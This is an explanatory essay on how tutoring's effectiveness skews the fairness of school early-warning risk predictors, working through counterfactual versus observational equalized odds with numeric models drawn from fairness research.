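# How the strength of an intervention affects the fairness of risk predictors that allocate help

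## How schools predict who needs a tutor, and the terms used

An early warning system is software that estimates each student's risk of a bad outcome, such as failing a course or dropping out, so that staff can step in beforehand. In American schools it usually uses attendance, behaviour and course grades, and Education Week (2024) reported that a large majority of districts had adopted one. The US National Center for Education Statistics found that 85% of public schools provided some kind of tutoring in the 2024–25 school year, and that schools judged 31% of their students to be behind grade level at the end of it. Colleges use similar tools. *Fairness Theatre* (McConvey, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) sketches a typical adviser at a Canadian college, who starts the autumn term with a list of forty flagged students and spends a month arranging meetings, tutoring and financial aid counselling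 for them, while students not on the list are not contacted.

Schools make the lists from past records. Suppose a high school wants to predict who will fail ninth-grade algebra. It takes the files of several earlier classes, with each student's absences, earlier grades and final result, and uses software to find patterns associated with failing. The result is a risk predictor, which calculates a score from a new student's file. The school flags everyone above some cut-off as high risk. But in those earlier years the school was already assigning tutors based on teachers' hunches, and some of the tutoring worked.

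Dana came in with a poor mark in mathematics and missed three weeks in the autumn. Her teacher found her a tutor, and she passed, but she would have failed without one. Her file now looks the same as that of a classmate who had the same mark and absences but passed without help. The software treats both files as evidence that students like this tend to pass. When a student in Dana's position enrols the following year, the risk score is therefore too low, and the tutor may go to somebody else. Adding a column for tutoring would not solve the problem, because some tutored students would have passed anyway, and their rows would also match Dana's.

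### Two outcomes, one of them unseen

Statisticians describe Dana's case with two outcomes. Her outcome without help, written Y0, is what would happen if she had no tutor. Her outcome with help, Y1, is what would happen if she had one. Both take the value 1 for failure and 0 for success, so Dana has Y0 = 1 and Y1 = 0. What the school can write down is the observed outcome, Y. With D = 1 for a student who gets a tutor and D = 0 for a student who does not,

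Y = D × Y1 + (1 − D) × Y0.

For Dana, Y = 0. A *rescued student* is one who, like Dana, would have failed without a tutor but had one and passed. The school records such a student as a success.

Nobody ever sees both Y0 and Y1 for the same person. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, called this the fundamental problem of causal inference. In one of his examples, a fourth grader spends a year on either a new arithmetic programme or the standard one and then takes a test. The school gets the score for the programme the student took, but even careful record-keeping cannot recover the score the student would have earned on the other.

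Averages, however, can be estimated, as Holland pointed out. If a school assigns tutors by lottery, the students who lose show how often students in general fail without a tutor, and the winners show how often they fail with one. Ordinary school records are harder to use this way because teachers tend to give tutors to the students who worry them most, so the students with and without tutors already differ before the tutoring starts.

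### Counts for a group of 100 students

The quantities that matter are easiest to see in an invented group, where both outcomes can be written in.

| Without a tutor | Had a tutor? | Observed outcome | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would fail | No | Failed | 20 |
| Would fail | Yes | Failed | 5 |
| Would fail | Yes | Passed (rescued) | 15 |
| Would pass | Yes | Passed | 10 |
| Would pass | No | Passed | 50 |

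A real school lacks the first column. Without it, the 15 rescued students and the 10 who never needed their tutors have identical entries.

Three rates from *Fairness in Risk Assessment Instruments* (Mishler, Kennedy and Chouldechova, 2021) summarise the table. The *need rate* is the share of a group that would fail without a tutor, P(Y0 = 1 | A = a), where A is a student's group, defined for example by race or family income. Here it is 40 in 100, or 0.4. The observed failure rate is lower, 25 in 100, because tutors rescued 15 students.

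The *opportunity rate*, o, is the share of those needy students who get a tutor, P(D = 1 | Y0 = 1, A = a). In the table, 20 of the 40 do, so o = 0.5. The ten tutors assigned to students who would have passed anyway do not count. The rate may change when a school starts using a predictor. The rate before that is the *baseline* opportunity rate.

*Intervention strength*, s, is the share of students who would pass with a tutor among those who would fail without one, or P(Y1 = 0 | Y0 = 1, A = a). Of the 20 needy students who had tutors, 15 passed. If the other 20 would have responded equally well, then 30 of the 40 would pass with a tutor, and s = 0.75. This assumption may not hold, because teachers may have picked the students most likely to respond. If it does hold, the share of the whole group that tutoring rescues from failing is the product of the three rates, 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.15.

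The table also has no row for students whom tutoring causes to fail. Mishler and colleagues rule out such students in their own example. When there are no such students, strength is the proportion by which failures would fall if everyone had a tutor, here from 40 to 10.

"Need" in this sense includes the ten of the 40 students in this group who would fail even with a tutor. One could object that a tutor is wasted on them. *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (Coston, Mishler and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes tools that identify the people at highest risk from tools that identify the people most likely to respond to help, and its measures mainly suit the former. The definitions above also focus on risk. A school that cared only about response would look for the 30 students who would fail without a tutor but pass with one.

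### One fairness test in two versions

Write S = 1 for a student whom the predictor flags as high risk. The *true positive rate*, t, is the share flagged among students who did fail, P(S = 1 | Y = 1). The *false positive rate*, f, is the share flagged among students who passed, P(S = 1 | Y = 0). Suppose that in the invented group the predictor flags 20 of the 25 who failed and 15 of the 75 who passed. Then t = 0.8 and f = 0.2. (Some authors count success as the positive result. For McConvey and colleagues a false positive is a struggling student whom the system misses.)

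The *counterfactual true positive rate* replaces the observed outcome with the outcome without help: P(S = 1 | Y0 = 1), the share flagged among all 40 students who would fail without a tutor. Calculating it requires q, the share of the 15 rescued students whom the predictor flags. If all 15 flagged students who passed were rescued, q = 1 and the counterfactual true positive rate is 35 in 40, or 0.875. If none of them were, q = 0 and the rate is 20 in 40, or 0.5. t and f are the same in both cases. The difference matters because, if the school gives tutors to exactly the students the predictor flags, the counterfactual true positive rate becomes the new opportunity rate.

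Fairness tests compare rates like these between groups. The one at issue here is *equalized odds*, which Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed for predictors in general. In its usual form, *observational equalized odds*, students with the same observed outcome must have the same chance of a flag whichever group they belong to:

P(S = 1 | Y = y, A = 0) = P(S = 1 | Y = y, A = 1), for y = 0 and y = 1.

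So t must be equal across the groups, and so must f. *Counterfactual equalized odds* is the same requirement with Y0 in place of Y:

P(S = 1 | Y0 = y, A = 0) = P(S = 1 | Y0 = y, A = 1), for y = 0 and y = 1.

Hardt and colleagues gave several reasons for their test. A perfectly accurate predictor always passes it, but a predictor that is accurate only for the majority does not. The test also needs data only on each student's group, flag and outcome, so schools and colleges can apply it to software that they buy from a vendor and cannot inspect. McConvey and colleagues applied equalized odds and two other measures to 168,550 student records to see what such a college could do. The counterfactual version is harder to apply because Y0 is missing for every student who had a tutor, and estimating it takes further assumptions.

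Mishler and colleagues give a more specific reason to want equalized odds when a flag brings help. They argue that what matters in the end is who gets a tutor, and that students who would fail without one should be equally likely to get one whatever their group. A predictor that meets counterfactual equalized odds guarantees equal opportunity rates if staff decide by the flag alone, or by the flag and other considerations that, among students with the same Y0, are unrelated to the flag or the group. Mishler and colleagues concede that staff with wide discretion can still undo this guarantee.

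Other popular tests do not guarantee this. Demographic parity requires only that the predictor flag the same share of each group. If one group has 40 needy students in 100 and another has 20, a predictor that flags 30 in each will miss at least ten needy students in the first group and flag at least ten in the second who would pass on their own. Predictive parity requires a flag to be equally reliable in each group, but equally needy students can still have unequal chances of getting a tutor. Except in very special conditions, no predictor can satisfy any two of the three tests at once, so a school has to choose among them.

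The argument from opportunity rates supports the counterfactual version of equalized odds. A school that checks its predictor against past results is using the observational version. Coston and colleagues give a classroom example of how far the two can diverge. Teachers use a model that perfectly predicts who would fail an exam without a tutor. Everyone who gets a tutor passes, but the sessions clash with girls' sports practice, so only boys attend. Suppose there are 20 boys and 20 girls, and five of each would fail without a tutor. The model flags those ten students; the five boys get tutors and pass, and the five girls fail. Among students who passed, the model flagged five of 20 boys and none of the 15 girls, so its false positive rate is 0.25 for boys and zero for girls. The observational test therefore finds the model unfair to boys, even though it correctly identified who needed help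 and the only students who needed a tutor and didn't get one were girls.

### Two meanings of "counterfactual"

The word "counterfactual" has another use in the fairness literature. Above, it refers to a change in the decision, such as whether the same student gets a tutor. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) considers a change to the person instead. It defines a decision about someone as fair if it would have been the same had that person belonged to another demographic group, and applies this definition to predictions of success in law school. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues, 2022) sorts causal definitions of fairness into two families by whether the change is to the decision or the person. Its running example is college admissions, where the outcome of interest is what happens if the college admits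 the applicant, whereas for tutoring it is what happens if the school provides no tutor.

The version that imagines changing the person suits tutoring poorly. Coston and colleagues describe a girl at high risk of failing because her parents and earlier teachers gave her less support than they would have given a boy. If a predictor treats her as though she had always been male, her risk looks low, which wrongly suggests that she doesn't need a tutor. Some statisticians also doubt that the imagined change makes sense. Holland held that a cause must be something that could, at least in principle, be a treatment in an experiment, which includes coaching by a teacher but not a student's race or gender. Counterfactual equalized odds avoids this dispute because the change it imagines is to tutoring, which a school can give or withhold.

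### Where the question came from

The criticism that prediction tools ignore the effects of decisions predates its application to schools. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2018), a catalogue of the assumptions behind such tools, observes that they usually consider the outcome under only one decision and treat the outcome under the alternative as known. Coston and colleagues argued that most risk tools estimate how likely a bad outcome is under the decisions people made in the past. Someone deciding whether to help needs to know how likely it is under the decision being considered, and the natural starting point is usually doing nothing. A tool built on past outcomes will underestimate the risk without help for the people whom past help benefited. Coston and colleagues therefore proposed judging both accuracy and fairness on the outcome without help.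 This is not yet routine practice. Five years later, *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) still urged researchers to treat a deployed predictor as a change of policy, and noted that most such systems are tested only for predictive accuracy.

Mishler, Kennedy and Chouldechova, who also co-wrote the 2020 paper, made intervention strength a variable in a model of a school district that assigns tutors to students from two groups. At a strength of zero, tutoring changes no student's outcome, so Y equals Y0 for every student and the observational and counterfactual tests are identical. Once tutoring works, the two tests can give different results. If a school relies on a predictor that passes the observational test, the question is then how needy students in each group fare as tutoring gets better. In particular, can a group end up with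 a lower opportunity rate than it had before the school adopted the predictor?

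## A model of tutoring in which a fair-looking predictor reduces help

Mishler and colleagues use a hypothetical school district to show how a predictor that looks fair can reduce help. The district already gives tutors to students whom staff expect to fail. It wants a predictor that will find these students more reliably and share the tutors fairly between a minority and a majority group. Only intervention strength varies, from 0 to 1, and it is always the same for both groups.

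| | Minority | Majority |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all students | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Need rate | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Baseline opportunity rate (o) | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Share with a tutor among students who would pass without one | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Share flagged among students who failed (t) | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Share flagged among students who passed (f) | 0.1 | 0.1 |

In the model, tutoring never causes a student to fail. Minority students are twice as likely to need a tutor, perhaps because of poverty or worse earlier schooling, and those who need one are more likely to have one already. A minority that had less help to begin with would not lose in the same way.

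The last two rows describe the predictor. Both rates are the same in both groups, so it satisfies observational equalized odds. It is also a good predictor by the usual standards, since it flags four in five students who fail and only one in ten who pass.

Mishler and colleagues stipulated the predictor's two rates instead of training it on student records, so poor data or careless modelling can't explain anything that goes wrong. But when tutoring gets stronger, more students pass, so a predictor that still flags 80% of failures and 10% of passes must be a different predictor. The results therefore compare many imaginary districts, each with a predictor that has these rates, rather than following one predictor as tutoring improves. A real school that trained a predictor on its own records might not reach 0.8 and 0.1 at every strength, because strong tutoring makes passing depend more on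 who happened to get a tutor, which may be hard to predict from a student's record.

The paper contains the numbers above, a graph of the counterfactual true positive rates and a claim about the intervention strength at which the minority starts to lose. The formulas, the remaining tables and the head counts below are new calculations from those numbers.

### How many needy students the predictor flags

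Start with the students in one group who would fail without a tutor. A share o of them had one, and the tutoring worked for a share s of those. Tutors therefore rescued o × s of the needy students, and the other 1 − o × s failed. The predictor flags a share t of the failures and a share q of the rescued students, so

counterfactual true positive rate = t × (1 − o × s) + q × o × s.

In this model q is equal to f, which means that the predictor flags rescued students exactly as often as anybody else who passed. Putting f in place of q and collecting terms gives

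counterfactual true positive rate = t − (t − f) × o × s.

The predictor has a chance t of flagging a needy student who fails, but only a chance f of flagging one whom a tutor rescues. It therefore misses more needy students when tutors have rescued more of them. The share of needy students it flags is 0.8 − 0.7 × 0.6 × s = 0.8 − 0.42s for the minority and 0.8 − 0.7 × 0.4 × s = 0.8 − 0.28s for the majority.

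Suppose a district has 10,000 students, 3,000 of them in the minority. In the minority, 1,200 students would fail without a tutor, and staff find tutors for 720 of them. At a strength of 0.5, tutoring saves 360 from failing, and the other 840 fail. The predictor flags 672 of the 840 and 36 of the 360. It therefore flags 708 of the 1,200 students who would fail without a tutor, or 0.59, which matches the formula.

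| Strength (s) | Minority (baseline 0.6) | Majority (baseline 0.4) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.695 | 0.730 | 0.035 |
| 0.5 | 0.590 | 0.660 | 0.070 |
| 0.75 | 0.485 | 0.590 | 0.105 |
| 1 | 0.380 | 0.520 | 0.140 |

The groups are equal only in the top row, where tutoring has no effect. At every other strength, the predictor misses a larger share of the minority's needy students, and the gap between the groups is 0.14 × s. The predictor therefore violates counterfactual equalized odds, although it satisfies the observational version. The violation comes entirely from the difference in miss rates among needy students. Students who would pass without a tutor always pass, so the predictor flags 10% of them in both groups.

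The formula relies on two assumptions. Mishler and colleagues state one of them: within a group, the flag depends only on the observed outcome, not on whether the student would have failed without help. They suggest that this would hold for a high-quality predictor of the observed outcome. Under this assumption, Dana, who passed algebra only because of a tutor, has a one in ten chance of being flagged, the same as a classmate who never needed a tutor. If the predictor flags students like Dana more often, it misses fewer students who need help.

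The other assumption, which is not in the paper but is needed to multiply o by s, is that among students who would fail on their own, having a tutor is unrelated to whether tutoring would work. Teachers may not choose students this way. Suppose again that tutoring would work for half of the minority's 1,200 needy students, and that 720 have tutors. If teachers had chosen every student who would respond, tutors would have rescued 600 students instead of 360, and the predictor would flag only 45% of the needy. If teachers had started with the students who would not respond, tutors would have rescued just 120, and the predictor would flag 73%. The share flagged could therefore be much lower or much higher than 59%, even with the same strength and the same number of tutored students.

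The need rate doesn't appear in the formula, which is a little surprising given an earlier theorem. Coston and colleagues proved that a predictor that meets observational equalized odds also meets the counterfactual version only if a particular balance holds between the two groups' outcomes, treatment rates and flags. They listed conditions that would guarantee this balance, including equal need rates and equal observed failure rates, and found it hard to see why the balance would hold without them. The tutoring model gives a simple example of how it could. If both groups had the same baseline opportunity rate, the gap would disappear at every strength, even if one group needed tutors twice as often as the other.

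A more accurate predictor would widen the counterfactual gap. If a predictor matches the observed outcome perfectly, with t = 1 and f = 0, its counterfactual true positive rate is 1 − o × s, and the gap between the groups grows from 0.14 × s to 0.2 × s. If tutoring always works, this predictor flags every needy student who had no tutor and none of those who had one, so it flags 40% of the minority's needy students and 60% of the majority's. Hardt and colleagues valued equalized odds partly because it rewards accuracy, but here it rewards accuracy about the observed outcome, when the relevant outcome is what would happen without tutoring.

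### When a group ends up with less help than before

A gap between groups is one kind of unfairness. Losing help that a group already had is another, and it can happen only under narrower conditions. If the school gives a tutor to every flagged student and to nobody else, the rates in the table become the new opportunity rates. A group is then worse off than before when

t − (t − f) × o × s < o,

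which rearranges to

s > (t − o) / (o × (t − f)).

This threshold is 0.2 / 0.42, or 0.476, for the minority and 0.4 / 0.28, or 1.43, for the majority. Strength can't exceed 1, so the majority's opportunity rate never falls below its baseline. Even when tutoring always works, that rate rises from 0.4 to 0.52.

Mishler and colleagues put the minority's threshold at 0.5, writing that for any greater strength its opportunity rate drops below baseline and the predictor "harms the minority group". That is correct but slightly cautious, since at 0.5 the rate has already slipped to 0.59. (The caption of their graph defines the baseline as the share tutored among students who would pass anyway. This is evidently a slip. For the minority that share is 0.3, and no strength would bring the group below it.)

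The threshold can also be stated as the share of needy students whom tutors rescue, which requires no assumption about how teachers choose. The minority loses once tutors have been rescuing more than (0.8 − 0.6) / 0.7, or about 29%, of its needy students. The majority would lose only if that share exceeded 57%, which is impossible when only 40% of its needy students have tutors.

A high baseline opportunity rate puts a group at a disadvantage because it is harder for the predictor to match and because it means past tutoring has turned more needy students into recorded successes. The threshold therefore falls quickly as the baseline rate rises.

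| Baseline opportunity rate | Strength above which the group loses |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | Never loses |
| 0.5 | 0.86 |
| 0.6 | 0.48 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0 |
| 0.9 | Loses at every strength, including 0 |

A group whose baseline is above t always loses. Staff were already finding tutors for more than 80% of its needy students, and this predictor never flags more than 80%, so the group would lose even if tutoring did nothing. A group never loses if its baseline is below t / (1 + t − f), which is 0.8 / 1.7, or about 0.47. This bound comes from setting the threshold equal to 1, the strength at which tutoring always works. Between 0.47 and 0.8, where the minority's baseline of 0.6 falls, the result depends on how strong the tutoring is. Randomised trials are the natural way to find out whether real tutoring is anywhere near the minority's threshold of 0.48.

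For a perfect predictor of the observed outcome, the lower boundary is exactly one half. When tutoring always works, using such a predictor moves tutors from the needy students who had them to the needy students who did not. A group therefore gains help if fewer than half of its needy students had tutors, and loses help if more than half did.

A school can't look up its own position in the table, because its records don't show who would have failed without help. Byun, Sam and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Fairness under Unobserved Confounding*, considered the same problem for medical treatment, where an auditor wants to know how often people at truly high risk get treated. They showed how to bound this rate without assuming that the records contain every risk factor the decision makers used. The method needs data from before the treatment was available. A school that kept files from before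 its tutoring programme began might be able to do something similar.

### What staff do with the flags

The harm to the minority depends on the school giving tutors to exactly the students the predictor flags. Mishler and colleagues assume this. Elsewhere they write that little is known about how decision makers respond to risk scores, and that judges seem to have limited faith in predictions of reoffending. Liu and colleagues mention a large pilot in which randomly chosen caseworkers gained access to a tool that recommended a programme for each jobseeker, but largely ignored it.

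*Discretion in the Loop* (Druchyna, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) provides closer evidence, from a randomised trial of college advising at Georgia State University. Five specially trained advisers worked with 520 students and could see a risk level for each. They held 5,269 meetings and recorded which of 20 kinds of intervention they made, such as correcting a student's schedule or sending the student to an instructor. The researchers tested whether each kind of intervention was still related to later grades or continued enrolment after accounting for everything an algorithm could have used. Five kinds were, and from this the researchers estimated that about two in three of the advisers' interventions plausibly drew on knowledge the algorithm lacked. The advisers wrote in their notes about money troubles and personal circumstances, among other things.

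This makes it hard to believe that staff would give help based on the flag alone. It is weaker evidence about who gets help in the first place, because every student in that part of the trial had an adviser, and the advisers were mostly deciding what kind of help to give. Druchyna and colleagues also had no record of the risk levels the advisers saw, and they describe their test as necessary but not sufficient for showing expertise.

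Staff discretion can reduce the harm without preventing it. Suppose staff follow the flags for a randomly chosen half of the students and their old habits for the rest. The minority's new opportunity rate is then halfway between its baseline of 0.6 and the rate in the first table of results. At a strength of 0.75 it is 0.54, compared with 0.485 if staff follow every flag. The loss is half as large, but the threshold is still 0.476, because averaging 0.6 with a lower number always gives less than 0.6.

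Staff could instead keep every student they would have chosen anyway and add the flagged ones. No group can lose this way. In the minority, 60% of needy students would have tutors as before. The other 40% would fail without one, and the predictor flags 80% of those, which brings the opportunity rate to 0.92. The majority's rate would be 0.88, and both rates hold at any strength. But if flags fall evenly on the students who don't need help, the district would have to provide tutors for 45.7% of its students, up from 29.4%.

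### The number of tutors

The original example changes the number of tutors too, in the opposite direction. At a strength of 0.5, a district of 10,000 students would have these numbers of tutored students before and after it starts to follow the flags:

| | Students | Tutored before | Tutored after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minority, would fail without a tutor | 1,200 | 720 | 708 |
| Minority, would pass without a tutor | 1,800 | 540 | 180 |
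| Majority, would fail without a tutor | 1,400 | 560 | 924 |
| Majority, would pass without a tutor | 5,600 | 1,120 | 560 |
| All students | 10,000 | 2,940 | 2,372 |

The share of students with tutors drops from 29.4% to 23.7%. In the model, t and f alone determine how many students the predictor flags, regardless of how many tutors are available. The flagged share falls from 28.2% at a strength of zero to 19.2% at a strength of 1, so it is always below the 29.4% of students who originally had tutors.

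The table also shows benefits from using the predictor. The share of tutors who go to students who need them rises from 44% to 69%, and the district reaches 352 more of these students with 568 fewer tutors. The minority's loss at this strength is only 12 students, and it would be odd for the district to accept even that loss while hundreds of tutors were unassigned.

Liu and colleagues point out that many programmes set the cut-off by budget, flagging as many people as they can serve. In *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025) used a mathematical model and the records of hundreds of thousands of German jobseekers to compare two ways of reaching more of the people in greatest need: serving slightly more people and predicting slightly better. Serving more people usually helped more, except when the predictor explained almost none or almost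 all of the variation in outcomes. If a district introduces a predictor and cuts tutoring by a fifth at the same time, the cut may therefore do much of the damage.

To separate them, we can suppose the district keeps all 2,940 tutors and assigns the spare ones by lottery among unflagged students. At a strength of 0.5, there are 568 spare tutors for 7,628 unflagged students, so each student has a 7.4% chance of getting one. The minority's opportunity rate becomes 0.59 + 0.41 × 0.074, or 0.62, slightly above its baseline. The missing tutors therefore caused the entire loss at this strength.

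The same calculation works for any strength. The predictor flags 2,820 − 896s students, which leaves 120 + 896s spare tutors and 7,180 + 896s unflagged students. An unflagged student misses out in the lottery with probability 7,060 / (7,180 + 896s). The predictor leaves a share 0.2 + 0.42s of the minority's needy students unflagged, so the group's new opportunity rate is

1 − (0.2 + 0.42s) × 7,060 / (7,180 + 896s).

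This equals 0.6 when s is about 0.56. Keeping the number of tutors constant therefore raises the minority's threshold from 0.476 to 0.56. The group still loses above that threshold, so idle tutors explain only part of the problem. Its opportunity rate is 0.54 at a strength of 0.75 and 0.46 at a strength of 1. The flags and the lottery together still satisfy observational equalized odds, because every unflagged student has the same chance of winning.

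The lottery also moves tutors between groups. Minority students make up 30% of students but originally had 1,260 tutors, 43% of the total. If the district reserved those 1,260 for minority students and held a separate lottery for any of them left over after flagged students had been assigned tutors, the threshold would rise to about 0.75. A school with risk scores could assign tutors in order of risk, which would probably work better than a lottery, but the model has only flags.

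### Which needy students the tutors rescue

The outcome looks worse when we count the students tutoring rescues, because opportunity rates include students who would fail even with a tutor. At a strength of 0.5, tutoring would work for 600 of the minority's 1,200 needy students. Under the old practice, 360 of these 600 have tutors and pass. The predictor treats them like other students who pass and flags only 36. The other 240 have no tutors and fail, and the predictor flags 192 of them. Once only flagged students get tutors, tutoring rescues 228 minority students, down from 360.

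Yet the number of needy minority students with tutors has hardly changed, from 720 to 708. The explanation is that tutoring doesn't work for 480 of the 708. Of those 480, 288 would have had a tutor under the old practice and failed anyway, which is why the predictor rates them as high risk.

Rescues rise from 280 to 364 in the majority but drop from 640 to 592 across the whole district, so 48 more students fail even though more needy students have tutors than before. If the district judged its new system by how many needy students it reached, it would see a large improvement despite the additional failures.

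The minority has fewer rescues than before at any strength above zero. Among the students whom a tutor would rescue, the predictor flags a share t × (1 − o) + f × o, which doesn't depend on strength. For the minority this share is 0.38, down from the 0.6 who had tutors before, and for the majority it is 0.52, up from 0.4. The calculation also assumes that the predictor flags failing students at the same rate whether or not a tutor would have helped them. The result relies heavily on the predictor flagging only 36 of the 360 students whom tutors used to rescue. A predictor that uses absences and earlier grades might well flag more of them, because their records can look just like those of needy students who never had a tutor.

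## Which group loses, and under what conditions

In the tutoring model, the minority loses because the predictor flags students whom tutors rescued as rarely as it flags anyone else who passed. Mishler and colleagues assumed this low rate, and a real predictor may behave differently. Some predictors flag most of the rescued students, and then the group that had less help can fall behind instead.

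### A formula for any flag rate of rescued students

As in the tutoring model, tutors rescue a share o × s of a group's needy students, and the others fail. If tutoring never causes anyone to fail, every student who failed was needy, so the predictor flags a share t of the needy students who failed. Letting it flag any share q of the rescued students, instead of f, gives

counterfactual true positive rate = t × (1 − o × s) + q × o × s = t − (t − q) × o × s.

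Suppose 100 students in a group would fail without help, tutors rescue 30 of them, and t is 0.8. The predictor flags 56 of the 70 who still fail. If q is 0.1, it also flags 3 of the rescued students, for a total of 59. If q is 0.8, it flags 24 of them, for a total of 80. If q is 1, it flags all 30, for a total of 86.

When q is below t, as in the tutoring model, the predictor misses more needy students as tutoring becomes more common or more effective. When q equals t, the counterfactual rate is t however strong the tutoring. When q is above t, the predictor finds rescued students more easily than failing ones, and past tutoring raises the counterfactual rate. How far q can be from t in each direction depends on t. If t is 0.8, q can be at most 0.2 higher but as much as 0.8 lower. If the predictor catches only 40% of failures, q can be as much as 0.6 higher but at most 0.4 lower.

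Liu and colleagues assume that tutoring never harms students (monotonicity), which keeps the meaning of t simple. Without this assumption, the students who failed would include some who would have passed without tutoring, and t would be an average over both kinds. The assumption can fail in practice, for instance if tutoring takes a student out of a class that was going well. In *Assessing Disparate Impacts of Personalized Interventions*, Kallus and Zhou (2019) studied disparities in who gets a beneficial intervention and derived bounds for cases where monotonicity may not hold.

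The formula also changes the point at which a group ends up with less help than before. If q is below t and t is above the baseline opportunity rate, this happens when

s > (t − o) / (o × (t − q)).

For a group with the minority's baseline of 0.6 and a t of 0.8, the threshold is 0.48 if q is 0.1 and 0.67 if q is 0.3. If q is 0.47 or more, the group never loses. When q is above t, a group can lose only if its baseline is also above t.

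However, a low false positive rate limits how high q can be. Rescued students are among those who passed, and the model's predictor flags only 10% of students who pass. When tutoring is strong, those flags would be too few to cover the minority's rescued students, even if all of them went to rescued students. The minority therefore loses whenever strength exceeds 0.83, whatever q is. So the harm in the model doesn't depend entirely on the assumption about rescued students, although that assumption lowers the threshold a good deal.

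### Which group the predictor misses more often

If t and q are each the same in both groups, the gap between the groups' counterfactual true positive rates is (t − q) multiplied by the difference in o × s. This gives four cases, depending on which group had more help before and whether q is below or above t. The table uses a t of 0.8, a strength of 0.5 in both groups, and baseline opportunity rates of 0.6 for the group with more help and 0.4 for the other.

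| Group with more help before | q | Needy students flagged, disadvantaged group | Needy students flagged, advantaged group | Group the predictor misses more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disadvantaged | 0.1 (below t) | 0.59 | 0.66 | Disadvantaged |
| Disadvantaged | 1 (above t) | 0.86 | 0.84 | Advantaged |
| Advantaged | 0.1 (below t) | 0.66 | 0.59 | Advantaged |
| Advantaged | 1 (above t) | 0.84 | 0.86 | Disadvantaged |

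The top row describes the tutoring model's situation. If the disadvantaged group instead had less help to begin with, a predictor with a low q benefits that group. More of the group's needy students failed, so more of them look risky in the records, and the group's opportunity rate rises from 0.4 to 0.66 if the school helps the students the predictor flags.

In the bottom row, the disadvantaged group had less help before, and the predictor also misses more of that group's needy students. Both groups still gain, and the difference between their opportunity rates shrinks from 0.2 to 0.02. A predictor can therefore violate counterfactual equalized odds and yet greatly improve on what the school was doing before.

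Strength can differ between groups too. A tutor may be better at teaching native speakers, or one group may have problems that tutoring can't fix. Since only the product o × s matters, a group can have fewer tutors and still have more rescued students. Say 40% of the disadvantaged group's needy students had tutors, who succeeded 90% of the time, while 60% of the advantaged group's needy students had tutors, who succeeded 50% of the time. Tutors then rescued 36% of the needy students in the disadvantaged group and 30% in the advantaged group. With a q of 0.1, the predictor flags 55% of the needy students in the disadvantaged group and 59% in the advantaged group.

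Wastvedt, Huling and Wolfson (2022), in *An intersectional framework for counterfactual fairness in risk prediction*, give the same warning for hospitals. If staff treat one group more often, or treatment works better for that group, its recorded outcomes differ more from what they would have been without treatment. A model could then pass an ordinary fairness check even though it discriminates against a group.

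The observational test can also err in the other direction, by rejecting a predictor that makes no mistakes. Coston and colleagues describe a classroom where boys and girls have the same chance of getting a tutor, but the tutor helps only the boys. A model that perfectly predicts who would fail without a tutor flags every student who needs one, so t and q are both 1 and it misses nobody in either group. It still has a higher false positive rate for boys, because boys who pass thanks to the tutor count as false positives.

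A school that cares about response more than risk would get different answers again. Kallus and Zhou argue that when an intervention is a benefit, such as job training, the disparity to worry about is unequal chances of getting it among the people who would respond to it. For tutoring, these responders are the students whom a tutor would rescue. As in the tutoring model, but with q in place of f, the predictor flags a share t − (t − q) × o of them at any strength. In the example with unequal strengths, the predictor flags 52% of the disadvantaged group's responders and only 38% of the advantaged group's, so the disadvantaged group is ahead by this measure even though the same flags put it behind by the other.

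### Where the flag rate of rescued students comes from

The value of q depends on which students had tutors and on which information in their records is available to the predictor; nobody chooses it directly. A small invented example shows this dependence, using a predictor trained on past results with no fairness constraint.

A school has 2,000 students. Half have profile H, with many absences and low grades, and 80% of them would fail without a tutor. The other half have profile L, and 40% of them would fail without one. Teachers have assigned tutors mostly to the students at higher risk, giving them to 90% of H students and 10% of L students. Within each profile, having a tutor is unrelated to whether a student would fail without one, and tutoring has the same strength for everyone. The school trains a predictor that uses only the profile, then flags every student in the profile with the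 higher observed failure rate. This flags 1,000 students, the same number who had tutors before, so a shortage of tutors can't explain any loss.

The observed failure rate is 0.8 × (1 − 0.9 × s) for H and 0.4 × (1 − 0.1 × s) for L. The H rate starts twice as high but falls much faster as tutoring improves. The two rates are equal when s is 0.4 / 0.68, or about 0.588.

| Strength (s) | H students who fail | L students who fail | Profile flagged | t | q | Needy students flagged |
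|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 40% | H | 0.67 | – | 67% |
| 0.25 | 62% | 39% | H | 0.61 | 0.95 | 67% |
| 0.5 | 44% | 38% | H | 0.54 | 0.95 | 67% |
| 0.75 | 26% | 37% | L | 0.59 | 0.05 | 33% |
| 1 | 8% | 36% | L | 0.82 | 0.05 | 33% |

Before the school had a predictor, its teachers found tutors for 63% of the students who would otherwise fail. With the predictor, that share is 67% when the intervention strength is below 0.588. Above 0.588, the ranking flips and the share falls to 33%. Because nearly all rescued students have profile H, q drops from 0.95 to 0.05 at the same point. The change is abrupt, unlike the gradual decline in the tutoring model.

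The flip causes many more students to fail. At a strength of 0.5, following the flags lowers the number of students who fail from 820 to 800. At 0.75, it raises the number from 630 to 900 because the H students lose their tutors. Retraining on the next year's results would rank H highest again. The observed true positive rate still improves, from about 0.5 just after the flip to 0.82 when tutoring always works. A school that judged the predictor by the share of recorded failures it catches would therefore rate it highest when tutoring always works, even though it then misses two thirds of the students in need.

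The flip occurs, and the predictor fails, when teachers choose well whom to help and the tutoring is effective. Strong tutoring alone isn't enough. If the school had assigned tutors by lottery to half of each profile, tutoring would have reduced both failure rates in the same proportion, and H would still have the higher rate however strong the tutoring was. The rescued students and the failing students would have the same mix of profiles, so q would equal t. If teachers favour H but the school still has tutors for half its students, the flip can occur only when more than two thirds of H students have a tutor.

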